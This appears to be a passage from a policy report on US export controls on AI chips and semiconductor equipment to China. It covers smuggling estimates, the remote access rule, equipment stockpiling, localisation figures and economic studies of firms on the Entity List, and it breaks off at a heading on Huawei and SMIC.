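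Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling that does not rely on enforcement cases. According to Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, the server imports China records from Taiwan are about 75 times as large as the server exports Taiwan records to China. This gap does not prove smuggling, because Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as an export to Malaysia and an import from Taiwan. The customs code also covers ordinary servers, which need no licence.

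The price of the servers is the stronger evidence. Those shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers. The average rose sharply in 2026 and exceeded that of servers sent to the United States. Nanos and colleagues conclude that many of the servers shipped through the two countries contain restricted AI chips. Some could instead contain H200s, which Chinese companies have been able to buy under licence since January 2026, so the price is better evidence that the servers hold AI chips than that the trade is illegal.

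Nanos and colleagues use these statistics to estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The figure is the customs value of suspicious servers, many of which went directly into China, not a total of the chips that officials have seized or traced. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. The Information has reported more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China that it connects to the former Megaspeed executive. The two figures may overlap, so adding them could count some sales twice.

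Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. The $11 billion would account for about a quarter of that. At $400,000 each, it would buy 27,500 eight-chip Blackwell servers, which draw about 14 kilowatts each, or just under 0.4 gigawatts in total. The rest must have arrived in earlier years or by routes that these statistics don't cover. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but they rely partly on private data that outsiders cannot check.

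The government gave no comparable estimate of renting. When BIS announced its remote access rule, it did not say how much computing power Chinese companies were using abroad, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Without a starting figure, it will be hard to tell how much the rule has achieved.

### How the remote access rule works

The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply chips to data centres whose customers are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement covers the first export, re-exports and later transfers, but not the rental contract itself. By regulating the sale of goods, which it clearly has the power to do, BIS could narrow its 2009 position without abandoning it.

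The rule applies only when those customers get "significant" computing power, defined as more than the equivalent of about 760 H200s or, at a score of about 36,000 each, 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Either number is less than half a percent of the chips in the largest cluster of early 2025. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one system, according to Morrison Foerster. It should therefore restrict the training of large models more than their everyday use, because separate data centres can each serve some of a model's users. SemiAnalysis expects a similar split, with Chinese developers training models in China and running them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

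BIS has less power over chips already in place. Data centres that exceeded the limit before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", a threat that works only on operators that want more American chips. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal as contestable.

The rule also requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS justified by citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence rules.

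Two gaps remain. The remote access limit does not apply to recommendation systems for online shops and social media, but the same chips can often train other kinds of AI, so enforcement again depends on what customers say they are using the chips for. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can also still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The pending Remote Access Security Act would address the second gap by bringing some foreign use of American data centres under export controls, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

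Suppliers have so far gone further than the rule requires. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that some sellers of Nvidia chips told cloud companies they would supply nothing if any capacity went to Chinese customers. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship servers already on order, and banks suspended loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled within about two weeks. Some of this caution may fade once companies understand the rule and BIS starts granting licences.

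### Whether leaky controls are still worth having

Controls that fail to stop the trade can still make it more expensive. Smugglers charge for their risk, deliveries are unreliable, and buyers of smuggled chips cannot easily ask Nvidia for repairs. If smuggling adds 50 percent to the price, the same budget buys a third fewer chips. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million by early November 2026. By then, Nvidia had imposed on its cloud partners a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers, so rented chips were running short as well.

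Demand for AI chips was growing everywhere, so a rising price does not prove that enforcement has improved. High prices also attract more smugglers and make Huawei's chips look like better value. For four years, the argument applied much less to renting, because a Chinese company that rented abroad broke no law and had no smuggler to pay. The Institute for Security and Technology called remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. While it stayed open, it also limited what smugglers could charge, because buyers who needed computing power but not the chips themselves could rent it in Malaysia instead.

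## Trade and sales data on equipment and memory

Customs and sales records are a better guide to chipmaking equipment than to smuggled AI chips, because most of the equipment trade is legal, the machines are hard to hide, and their makers report sales to investors by region. The records clearly show that Chinese factories bought enormous amounts of foreign equipment while Washington and its allies were still negotiating restrictions. They are much weaker evidence of how the factories used it, or of what they would have bought without the controls.

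### The buying surge

When the October 2022 rules came out, China accounted for about 30 percent of the major equipment makers' sales. Dylan Patel told Welch and Schneider that the share then rose to the high 40s and peaked at 49 percent for some companies. ASML made 49 percent of its machine sales in China in the first half of 2024, according to *ASML* (2026), an article on the Hungarian technology site HardverFokusz.hu.

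Weak demand elsewhere explains part of the rise in China's share of sales. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that American and EU equipment exports to the rest of the world began to fall in the second half of 2022. Suppose a company sells 30 machines in China and 70 elsewhere. To raise China's share to 49 percent, it has to sell 67 machines there if its other sales hold steady, but only 54 if they drop to 56.

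Gregory Allen estimated in December 2024 that Chinese buyers had stockpiled three to five years' worth of equipment. In July 2024, the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, had told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, an analysis of the toolmakers' finances, Allen took this to mean that many machines were still waiting to be installed. Sales figures don't measure chip output, because a delivered machine may sit in a warehouse, run below capacity or turn out many faulty wafers. Allen said that SMIC still lacked the equipment to make as many 7 nm chips as it wanted.

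Allen expected Chinese equipment purchases to fall within a year or two as factories worked through their stocks. Patel expected them to stay high for longer and was closer for 2025. Equipment sales in China were $49.3 billion that year, compared with $49.6 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEAJ (2026). China's share of the world total fell from 42 to 37 percent because Taiwan nearly doubled its purchases and South Korea bought a quarter more. China's share of ASML's sales also fell, from 41 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025. A falling share in those years therefore doesn't mean that Chinese factories stopped buying.

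In December 2025 SEMI, the industry's international association, forecast a gradual decline in Chinese purchases from 2026. China accounted for 43 percent of the American toolmaker Lam Research's sales in the September quarter of 2025, 26 percent in the June quarter of 2026 and 35 percent, or $2.89 billion, in the following quarter. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) reports that Lam blamed licensing rules for reducing its Chinese revenue and warned that the effect could grow. Because China's share varies so much between quarters, a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

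### Why slow rules reward early buying

A firm that expects a ban has to weigh the cost of buying equipment too early against the cost of being too late. Suppose it will need a machine in three years, that buying now would cost an extra $15 million in tied-up money and storage, and that having no machine would cost $100 million in lost profit. Buying now is then worthwhile if the chance of a ban within three years is above 15 percent. Cheap state finance lowers that threshold.

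Washington's yearly updates and long talks with allies made buyers think those odds were higher, but left the market open. A rule that took effect without warning would have given buyers no time to order, but Washington could hardly have persuaded allied governments without giving some warning.

If Allen's estimate is right, the stockpiled machines would cover planned needs until some time between late 2027 and late 2029, so the December 2024 restrictions would have little effect on those plans at first. Stockpiling gives only partial protection, because stored machines still need servicing and spare parts, and buyers had to guess years ahead which models they would want. It can also slow localisation for a while, because a factory with many foreign machines in storage has less reason to order Chinese ones. Allen offers this as one explanation for slower growth among Chinese toolmakers after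 2021.

### High-bandwidth memory

Chinese companies could buy high-bandwidth memory freely until the end of 2024. According to Patel, China was Samsung's largest customer for this memory and took about 30 percent of Samsung's sales of it, and most of China's share went into Huawei's Ascend processors. Samsung had 38 percent of the world market in 2023, which suggests that its sales to China were roughly a tenth of the world's supply.

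For more than two years before the December 2024 rule was published, buyers could see that AI chips were restricted and the memory for them was not, though the month between the rule's publication and its effective date attracted the most attention. It is much harder to establish how much memory they stockpiled than how many machines. International customs statistics have a single code for memory chips, so they don't distinguish high-bandwidth memory for AI processors from ordinary memory for laptops.

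Stockpiled memory is also used up as AI processors are made, whereas a stockpiled etching machine can process wafers for many years. If each processor needs eight stacks, a million stacks will equip 125,000 processors. The memory restriction was therefore likely to have its full effect sooner than the equipment rules, unless a Chinese supplier was ready before the stocks ran out. Patel thought CXMT's HBM subsidiary was about a year from production. BIS also still allowed direct sales of HBM2, the oldest type in use, to customers who would not put it in AI chips.

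### Which countries gained

Bonnet and colleagues tested whether American controls pushed Chinese orders to other countries, using monthly exports from the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia between January 2017 and August 2024. The data cover 32 customs categories. Seventeen of these are for equipment, and US controls affected five of the 17.

Their method compares exports of the restricted products to China, before and after each American rule, with two other flows: the same products sold to other countries, and unrestricted chip-related products sold to China. The first comparison removes changes in worldwide demand for a product, and the second removes changes in China's demand for chip-related goods in general. What remains is the estimated effect of the control. The statistical model gives it as a coefficient β, which converts to a percentage as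 follows:

change in exports = 100 × (e^β − 1)

The estimated increase in equipment exports from the six non-American exporters is 66 percent (β = 0.508), which Bonnet and colleagues put at about $11.45 billion a year. EU exports rose by 139 percent, Singapore's by 94 percent and Japan's by 65 percent, while Taiwan's fell by 38 percent. South Korea and Malaysia showed no significant change. A stricter test, which also allows for changes in each country's demand for broader groups of products, gives an increase of about 37 percent (β = 0.313). The direction of the result looks secure, but its size depends on how much of the Chinese building boom is counted as an effect of the controls.

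China seems to have bought more equipment from other countries without buying less from the United States, which looks more like stockpiling than substitution. The study describes this as a shift toward suppliers outside the United States, but American equipment exports showed no significant change, and they should have fallen if Chinese factories had simply replaced American machines.

The timing also fits stockpiling. The increase was small at first and grew after about eight months. For the October 2022 rules, that would be mid-2023, after the Dutch and Japanese governments had announced their own controls. Bonnet and colleagues accept that Chinese buyers were rushing to buy before those controls took effect, and their method cannot separate this rush from a response to the American controls. Their data also end in August 2024, too early to show whether the higher purchases would last.

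Customs data have another weakness because they record where a machine was shipped from, not which company sold it. KLA and Applied Materials make equipment in Singapore, and Lam has its largest factory in Malaysia. Allen compared these three companies' sales in China with all US exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Their sales were 1.1 times those exports in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024, so roughly two-thirds of their 2024 sales in China must have come from factories outside the United States. Some of Singapore's 94 percent increase was probably equipment that American companies made there, and American companies' sales grew even though US exports were flat.

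Industry sources told Allen that much of this move began as a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to goods shipped from the United States. The controls thus took some manufacturing work away from the United States without denying China the machines. The wider foreign direct product rule of December 2024 was partly a response to this.

### How much of the equipment is Chinese

Published estimates of localisation run from 3 to 50 percent, mostly because they measure different things.

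| Share | Year | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 2023 | Chinese toolmakers' part of world equipment sales, by value | Allen |
| 9.6% | 2023 | Their part of equipment sales to all customers in China, by value | Allen |
| 15% | About 2023 | The same, as estimated by Bernstein, a research firm | Allen |
| 23% | 2025 | Their part of what Chinese companies spent on new equipment | 이 |
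| 35%, up from 25% in 2024 | 2025 | Their part of the machines installed in factories in China | 이, Wang |
| 40% | 2025 | Their part of the Chinese market for etching and thin-film deposition | CSIS |
| About 30% | 2025 | Chips made in China as a part of all chips used there | CSIS |
| 50% | 2026, forecast | Chinese suppliers' part of the Chinese AI chip market | CSIS |

The last three figures come from CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026), by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell. It argues that the controls have clearly sped up localisation, and its main evidence is that the Chinese share of the equipment market rose from 10–15 percent before the controls to 35 percent in 2025.

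That comparison mixes two measures. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean trade paper ETNews, reports both for 2025, citing the Chinese research firm JiWei. Chinese toolmakers received 23 percent of the money that Chinese companies spent on new equipment but supplied 35 percent of the installed machines. The shares differ because the most expensive machines, above all for lithography, are still foreign. By value in both years, the Chinese share rose from 9.6 or 15 percent in 2023 to 23 percent in 2025. That is fast growth, but much slower than the CSIS comparison suggests.

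Even the 35 percent figure is ambiguous. 이 describes it as a share of all the machines in Chinese factories, but that share would be very hard to raise by ten points in one year. If 60 percent of the new machines had been Chinese-made, the total number of machines in the country would have had to grow by 40 percent during 2025. The figure makes more sense as a share of the machines installed during the year, which also fits the wording of *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026).

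According to Allen, the 2015 plan's target of 30 percent for 2025 applied only to equipment used at 20–14 nm. For the older 90–32 nm processes, the target was 50 percent by 2020. CSIS says that 35 percent beat the 2025 target, but it also thinks the recent gains probably reflect sales to older production lines, so they don't show that China met the 20–14 nm target.

The meaning of "domestic" also varies. A count of chips made in China includes those from Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories there. Market shares for AI chips normally go by the seller's nationality, so a Huawei processor would count as Chinese even if TSMC made the silicon. And a Chinese etching machine may contain foreign parts.

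### Whether the controls caused the shift

Allen, like FDD, mainly argues that Beijing's drive for self-reliance predates the controls. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and the 2015 plan set dates for domestic machines, including immersion DUV lithography by 2025 and EUV by 2030. NAURA received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the country-wide controls. Allen also found that research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers had grown very fast since 2015, but more slowly in the two most recent years. If the October 2022 rules had set off a boom, one would expect that growth to have sped up.

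Shivakumar and colleagues accept that the policy is old but stress that it had achieved little before the controls. Like Triolo, they argue that the controls brought in the customers that official pressure had not, by making foreign suppliers look unreliable.

The two CSIS studies partly describe different periods. Allen's market-share data end in 2023, when factories were still stockpiling foreign machines, and Chinese toolmakers made their rapid gains in 2024 and 2025. The newer figures therefore weaken Allen's point that growth had slowed, but they don't affect the evidence that Beijing wanted self-reliance long before the controls.

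One of Allen's examples also supports the other side. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, which occupied more than 800 people full time at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant US controls applied to YMTC then, but it feared future ones after Washington had cut off the telecommunications company ZTE from American chips in April 2018. If fear of controls changed buyers' behaviour, a comparison of the years before and after October 2022 will miss part of the effect. Allen grants that the controls increased the desire for Chinese equipment, but points out that toolmakers also needed parts and expertise, which the later rules made harder to get.

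Other causes also moved Chinese factories toward domestic equipment in 2025 and 2026. 이 reports that a worldwide equipment shortage was sending them to domestic suppliers, and the state was pressing them to buy Chinese too. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) describes record orders driven by AI investment, though late deliveries of components could delay the machines. Chinese toolmakers may also be using low prices to gain market share. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of ten listed companies increased their revenue by 14 to 49 percent in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly did not improve.

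These figures cannot show what Chinese factories would have bought without the controls. Allen thinks they would have spent about as much in total, but more of it on advanced machines. American toolmakers told CSIS in 2025 that their Chinese sales were still growing, but would have grown much faster if customers had not been designing out their products. The toolmakers know best what orders they lost, but they have an interest in a high estimate.

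### What American exporters report

The same interest affects the US-China Business Council's August 2026 survey, in which 82 percent of companies with delayed licences said that a non-American supplier offered a comparable product (Zheng, 2026, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*). The council polled its members in July and received 31 responses, mainly from companies in technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare, so the survey covers much more than chips.

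Fewer still seem to have answered the question about alternatives. The percentages for that question (9, 27, 36, 55, 64, 73 and 82) are all rounded multiples of one-eleventh, so the 82 percent probably means nine companies out of eleven. Seven of them would have named both Chinese and other foreign suppliers. One company's answer would change each percentage by about nine points.

Seventy-three percent of the companies said they had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of the delays, so many customers evidently bought the alternatives rather than wait, even if those were inferior. In the US-China Business Council's larger annual survey, which had 175 respondents, about 40 percent of companies reported harm from US export controls. That is better evidence that the problem is widespread, but it comes from the same membership.

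According to BIS's reports to Congress, which Zheng cites, the average time to process a licence application rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025, although the agency handled nearly 20 percent fewer applications. These averages don't depend on exporters' opinions, but they cover only completed cases, so they leave out the applications that have been waiting longest.

Uncertain licences can also push allied companies toward Chinese equipment. In 2025 Washington withdrew Samsung and SK Hynix's standing permission to bring American machines into their Chinese factories and replaced it with one-year licences. By August 2026 both were testing machines from the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, according to a Japan Times report that Khalid cites, partly because they worried that Washington might cut off spare parts for their existing American machines. Neither had decided to use the Chinese machines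 on a large scale.

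## Statistical studies of restricted Chinese firms

Trade figures cannot show what Chinese companies would have done without the controls, so economists estimate this by comparing restricted companies with similar unrestricted ones. Some studies find that restricted companies did more research and filed more patents, while others find that they filed fewer patents and shrank. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the studies cover different rules and outcomes.

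### How the comparison works

The usual method is called difference-in-differences. Researchers take the change in the restricted companies and subtract the change in the unrestricted ones:

effect = (restricted after − restricted before) − (unrestricted after − unrestricted before)

Suppose the average restricted company raises its research spending from 100 to 150, while similar unrestricted companies raise theirs from 100 to 130. The estimated effect of the control is 20, because 30 of the 50 increase would probably have happened anyway. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the effect at 50.

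The method assumes that the two groups would have grown similarly without the control. Researchers can't test this directly, but they check whether the groups followed similar trends beforehand. The method also assumes that the control did not affect the unrestricted companies and that nobody reacted before it began.

Restricted and unrestricted companies are rarely alike to begin with, because BIS doesn't choose which companies to restrict at random. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found that BIS was more likely to put Chinese companies on the Entity List if they were productive and received large subsidies. Most of the studies therefore match each restricted company with an unrestricted one that had a similar record.

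### The 2007 rule on military goods

In June 2007 BIS issued the China Military Catch-All Rule, which required American exporters of goods in 59 product groups to get a licence if they knew, or should have known, that the goods would be put to military use in China. A July 2006 draft had covered 77 groups, but BIS dropped 18 after reviewing the products' military value, the size of American exports and the supply from other countries.

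The dropped products provide an unusually good comparison. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed about 10,000 Chinese manufacturers until 2013 and compared those that had imported any of the 59 restricted products before 2007 with those that had imported only dropped ones.

Compared with the other group, the affected companies cut their imports of restricted goods from the United States by 89.5 percent. Their total imports of those goods fell by 55.4 percent, so suppliers in other countries replaced only part of the lost American supply. The affected companies increased their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Patents related to the restricted goods rose by 65.1 percent and all others by 41.6 percent. Companies that only wanted to copy the missing products would have had little reason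 to patent so widely, so some of the affected companies were probably looking for ways to do without those products.

The extra research did not make up for the lost imports, at least by 2013. Sales at the affected companies fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent, relative to the comparison group.

Liu and colleagues also studied Chinese companies that sold the affected importers domestic versions of the restricted goods. These suppliers' related patents rose by 361 percent, which is only 0.07 extra applications per supplier each year, or about one a year for every 14 suppliers. The tax invoices that identify the suppliers date from 2014, seven years after the rule. If the importers had switched to the most inventive suppliers by then, the estimated effect of the rule would include inventiveness that those suppliers already had.

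The evidence on patents is stronger than the evidence on research spending. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely, the increase in patents remained but the increase in spending was no longer statistically significant. Part of the increase in patents may reflect companies filing for strategic reasons. The restricted products included more electronics than the dropped ones, and research cited by Hayakawa and Yang found that Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment and computers were especially prone to strategic filing between 2007 and 2011. However, the number of applications that examiners later granted also rose, which would be unlikely if the companies had only been filing worthless ones.

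### Companies on the Entity List

The 2007 rule restricted particular goods, whereas the Entity List cuts a named company off from nearly everything under US export control. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), estimated that listing reduced companies' patent filings by 9.9 percent. The estimated reduction was 14.0 percent after adjusting for patent quality, measured by how often later patents cited each one. The study identified 182 Entity List companies in an international patent database and compared those that BIS had added between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted companies in the same sector that had similar patent records.

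The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies without American partners became more likely to patent after BIS listed them. The decline was also smaller among the companies with the most patents, and in sectors where China was already close to the United States. A listing therefore seems to do the most damage to companies that depend on American knowledge as well as American goods.

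Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, studied manufacturers on China's stock exchanges from 2013 to 2022. They concluded that being placed on the US Entity List raised a company's research intensity, the ratio of its research spending to its size, by 16.58 percent. The number of patents changed little or not at all.

Research intensity, the ratio of research spending to total assets, can also rise because a company's assets shrink. Hayakawa and Yang looked at spending and assets separately, using data on manufacturing and information technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges from 2015 to 2022. Research spending did not change significantly after a listing, but assets fell by about 6 percent. If a company's research spending stays at 5 while its assets fall from 100 to 94, its research intensity rises from 5 to 5.3 percent, an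 increase of 6.4 percent. That is less than half the increase Hu and colleagues found. The fall in assets also disappeared when Hayakawa and Yang used a second method, so it explains at most part of the higher intensity.

State subsidies to listed companies rose by about 23 percent in the year of the listing. The increase went mainly to companies whose licence applications BIS presumed it would deny. Companies that could still get licences case by case built up inventories instead, presumably in case BIS became stricter.

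*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, reports the largest losses. It covers 149 Entity List companies, private and publicly traded, from 2012 to 2024. On average over the five years after a listing, revenue was 58 percent lower than the comparison implied, total assets 36 percent lower and employment 33 percent lower. The revenue loss grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth. Profits and solvency, the ability to cover long-term debts, did not change significantly.

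The solvency result is weak evidence that listed companies survive, because Albertson and colleagues included only those that kept reporting for at least three years. The companies were also fairly small, averaging about ¥700 million in revenue and 640 employees before listing, so the study's average results may not apply to a company as large as Huawei.

The revenue losses may also be partly an accounting effect. A company that moves its business to an unlisted affiliate reports less revenue even though the business continues, and the data don't show how often this happened.

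### What happened to the suppliers

When BIS restricts a Chinese company, its American suppliers also lose business. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, compared such suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no restricted customers. It covered the Entity List and two related BIS lists. In the 20 trading days after BIS restricted a customer, the suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent after allowing for general market movements, a total loss of $130 billion in market value across 156 suppliers. Over the following three years, their revenue was 8.6 percent lower and their employment 6.6 percent lower than would be expected from the comparison companies.

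The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted, and did not find enough new customers elsewhere to replace them. Crosignani and colleagues suggest the suppliers feared further controls, or feared that other Chinese buyers would pass goods on to the restricted companies.

The CSIS commentary *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?* accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that those companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. In its view, the worst outcome is that a foreign company makes the sale instead and helps China catch up.

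The New York Fed study also gives some evidence of how the restricted Chinese companies replaced their suppliers. These companies formed about 50 to 60 percent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers than the comparison implied. The Chinese share of their suppliers rose by about a third, the American share fell by about a quarter, and the total number of suppliers changed little. This looks like localisation, but a count of suppliers doesn't measure how much each one sold or how good its products were. The data come from company filings, websites and news reports, and a restricted company has good reason to advertise its Chinese suppliers and keep quiet about any remaining American ones. The results also rest on only 211 yearly observations of restricted companies.

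Suppliers in allied countries also gained, with revenue rising roughly 14 to 17 percent after the United States restricted one of their Chinese customers. That figure covers their worldwide sales, and it seems too large to be explained by extra orders from a few Chinese companies alone. For non-American suppliers from all regions, the increase was only 3 to 5 percent and barely statistically significant.

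Investors expected Chinese suppliers to benefit. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a very preliminary paper, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) report that the share prices of an Entity List company's Chinese suppliers rose when BIS announced the listing, while those of its American suppliers fell.

### Why the results conflict

The table shows how little the main studies overlap. A dash means that the study did not estimate the effect.

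| Study | What BIS restricted | Research spending | Patents | Sales or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, on the 2007 rule | Goods | +49.1% | +41.3% | −3.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | Companies | – | −9.9% | – |
| Hu and colleagues | Companies | +16.58% relative to size | Little or no change | – |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Companies | No significant change | – | No significant change |
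| Albertson and colleagues | Companies | – | – | −58% |

The type of control probably matters most. A manufacturer that lost one imported component in 2007 could still buy other American goods, work with American engineers and sell to its usual customers, so it had most of what it needed to solve that one problem. A company on the Entity List loses many suppliers at once, and often its research partners and some customers too. It may be just as eager to innovate but less able to.

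Some of the results are compatible because they measure different things. A company can lose sales and still do more research, as the importers did after 2007. A critic of the controls who cites higher research intensity and a supporter who cites lost sales may be describing the same company.

The studies also count patents differently. The study of the 2007 rule used Chinese patent records and included utility models, a cheaper kind of patent for minor improvements that Chinese examiners check only lightly. Cao and colleagues excluded utility models and used records from patent offices around the world. They also excluded companies with fewer than three years of patenting, and so missed many of the newcomers that helped raise the total after 2007. A company can file fewer patents without becoming less inventive. It has less reason to patent abroad if it has lost its foreign markets, and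 it may prefer to keep its inventions secret if it is under American scrutiny.

Subsidies make patents still harder to interpret. If officials reward companies for the number of patents they file, a restricted company that receives more state money may file more without making better products, so its patent count would partly reflect Beijing's response to the control.

Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in revenue, but Albertson and colleagues found a very large fall. Hayakawa and Yang could follow companies only until the year after the listing, while the losses in the MITRE study grew over five years. They also counted a company as restricted if another member of its corporate group was listed, although the restrictions do not automatically extend to affiliates. Including companies that could still buy American goods would make any loss look smaller.

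The listing can also affect the comparison companies. Suppose a listed company and its unlisted rival each have sales of 100, and the listing moves orders worth 20 from the listed company to the rival. Their sales are now 80 and 120, so the estimated loss is 40, twice the real one, even though the industry's total sales haven't changed. If the rival instead depends on the same American partners and its sales fall to 90, the estimated loss is only 10.

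The MITRE study may overestimate the effect of listing because its comparison companies came from the same industries as the listed ones and may have picked up orders that those lost. Cao and colleagues found that unlisted Chinese companies in the same technical fields as the listed ones also filed fewer patents, so the 9.9 percent decline may be an underestimate. They also found that patenting fell in fields that build on the listed companies' technology and rose in fields from which that technology draws ideas.

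Timing may explain some of the rest. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, studied companies on China's stock exchanges from 2010 to 2017. They found that the Entity List reduced innovation at first, partly because companies had to use worse imports and had less money for research, but led them to spend more on research in the long run. The increase in patents after 2007 also grew over several years. A study that ends soon after a listing may therefore miss any later recovery.

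### How much applies to the October 2022 rules

None of these studies measures how the October 2022 rules affected Chinese companies. The study of the 2007 rule ends in 2013, and Cao and colleagues examined companies that BIS had listed by 2019. Hu and colleagues used data ending in 2022, as did Hayakawa and Yang. The MITRE data run to 2024 but include only companies with three years of results after their listing, which excludes the 491 Chinese companies that BIS added in 2023 and 2024.

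The main problem is the lack of a comparison group, which more recent data would not solve. Every AI developer in China lost legal access to Nvidia's A100 under the same rules, and every advanced chip factory lost its American engineers. Albertson and colleagues explain that when a control covers all the companies in an industry, there are no similar unrestricted companies to compare them with, so the method's estimates are guesses.

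The possible comparison groups for restricted firms are all poor. Chinese factories using older processes could still buy most equipment, but they also stockpiled and gained orders from buyers who wanted domestic chips. Companies in other Chinese industries did not experience the boom in AI spending that began soon after the October 2022 rules. Foreign chipmakers had different subsidies and customers. Some Chinese companies also began adapting years before the rules, as the memory maker YMTC did in 2019, so their earlier records already include part of the response.

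Researchers could instead compare Chinese companies that relied heavily on restricted American products with those that relied on them less. This would show whether the more exposed companies did worse or innovated more, but it would miss any effect all the companies shared. If the rules led every Chinese chipmaker to raise its research budget by 20 percent, the comparison would show no effect.

Bonnet and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing products instead of companies, so their trade study could cover October 2022. But it measures what China imported, not what Chinese companies invented or learned to make.

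The earlier results may still suggest what to expect, but they support different predictions. The 2007 rule is the closer precedent in one respect, because it restricted goods, including some semiconductors, for many companies at once. It gave Chinese suppliers new customers and left them free to buy most American machines and parts. The October 2022 rules also gave Chinese toolmakers new customers but restricted the American parts they needed, so their response should have been weaker than the 2007 precedent implies. But the 2022 rules were also much harder on buyers, which strengthened the incentive to find substitutes.

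The World Bank study gives another reason to expect a weaker response in the most difficult technologies. It found that the Entity List hurt patenting more in sectors where China was further behind the United States, and few gaps were wider than the one in advanced lithography. Even a large increase in patents would not show that the gap was closing, because a company can patent hundreds of improvements to a lithography machine years before it can build one that works in a factory. Liu, Liu and colleagues leave open whether the innovation after 2007 led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

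### What the designers could have used

Almost none of this evidence existed when officials wrote the October 2022 rules. The first version of the study on the 2007 rule, the World Bank and New York Fed studies, and the study by Hu and colleagues all came out in 2024. But officials could already draw on warnings from critics of the 2007 rule, who had said by 2008 that it would lead China to buy elsewhere, make the goods itself and innovate.

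A 2018 study found that a trade blockade during the Napoleonic Wars led French manufacturers to adopt mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting effects on industry. By 2021, research on Russia had shown that companies under Western sanctions could even gain, because the state compensated them with subsidies. But another study of Russia found large losses, and 2020 research on China found that companies in restricted technical fields performed worse. The paper by Yu, Wang and Zhang, which seems to date from the spring of 2022, found early damage followed by more research. From these studies, officials could reasonably have predicted that Chinese companies would respond with more research, but not how much more or how soon it would produce results.

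Officials had better evidence by December 2024, when BIS tightened the rules again. The New York Fed study had shown that restricted companies turned to Chinese suppliers, which supported BIS's decision to restrict those suppliers' inputs too. The World Bank study suggested that ending research partnerships might slow a Chinese company more than denying it a particular product, though American companies with Chinese research partners also filed fewer patents. The MITRE study is dated 15 January 2026, the same date as the rule that reopened H200 sales, so it came too late to influence that rule.

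The 2007 rule required a licence only for military uses, yet trade statistics had long shown that imports of the restricted goods fell steeply among ordinary manufacturers. Many American exporters, especially smaller ones, could not tell which Chinese customers had military ties, so they stopped selling. The New York Fed study found similar caution more recently. The big American toolmakers, however, kept selling China whatever the rules allowed after October 2022. The same wording can therefore be too strict for a small exporter that cannot afford to investigate its customers and too loose for a large one with a legal department.

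## Case histories of Chinese chipmakers

Company histories provide different evidence from statistical studies. Engineers can cut open a phone chip to examine how it was made, and a company that loses a supplier has to find another, change its design or stop production.

### Huawei and SMIC

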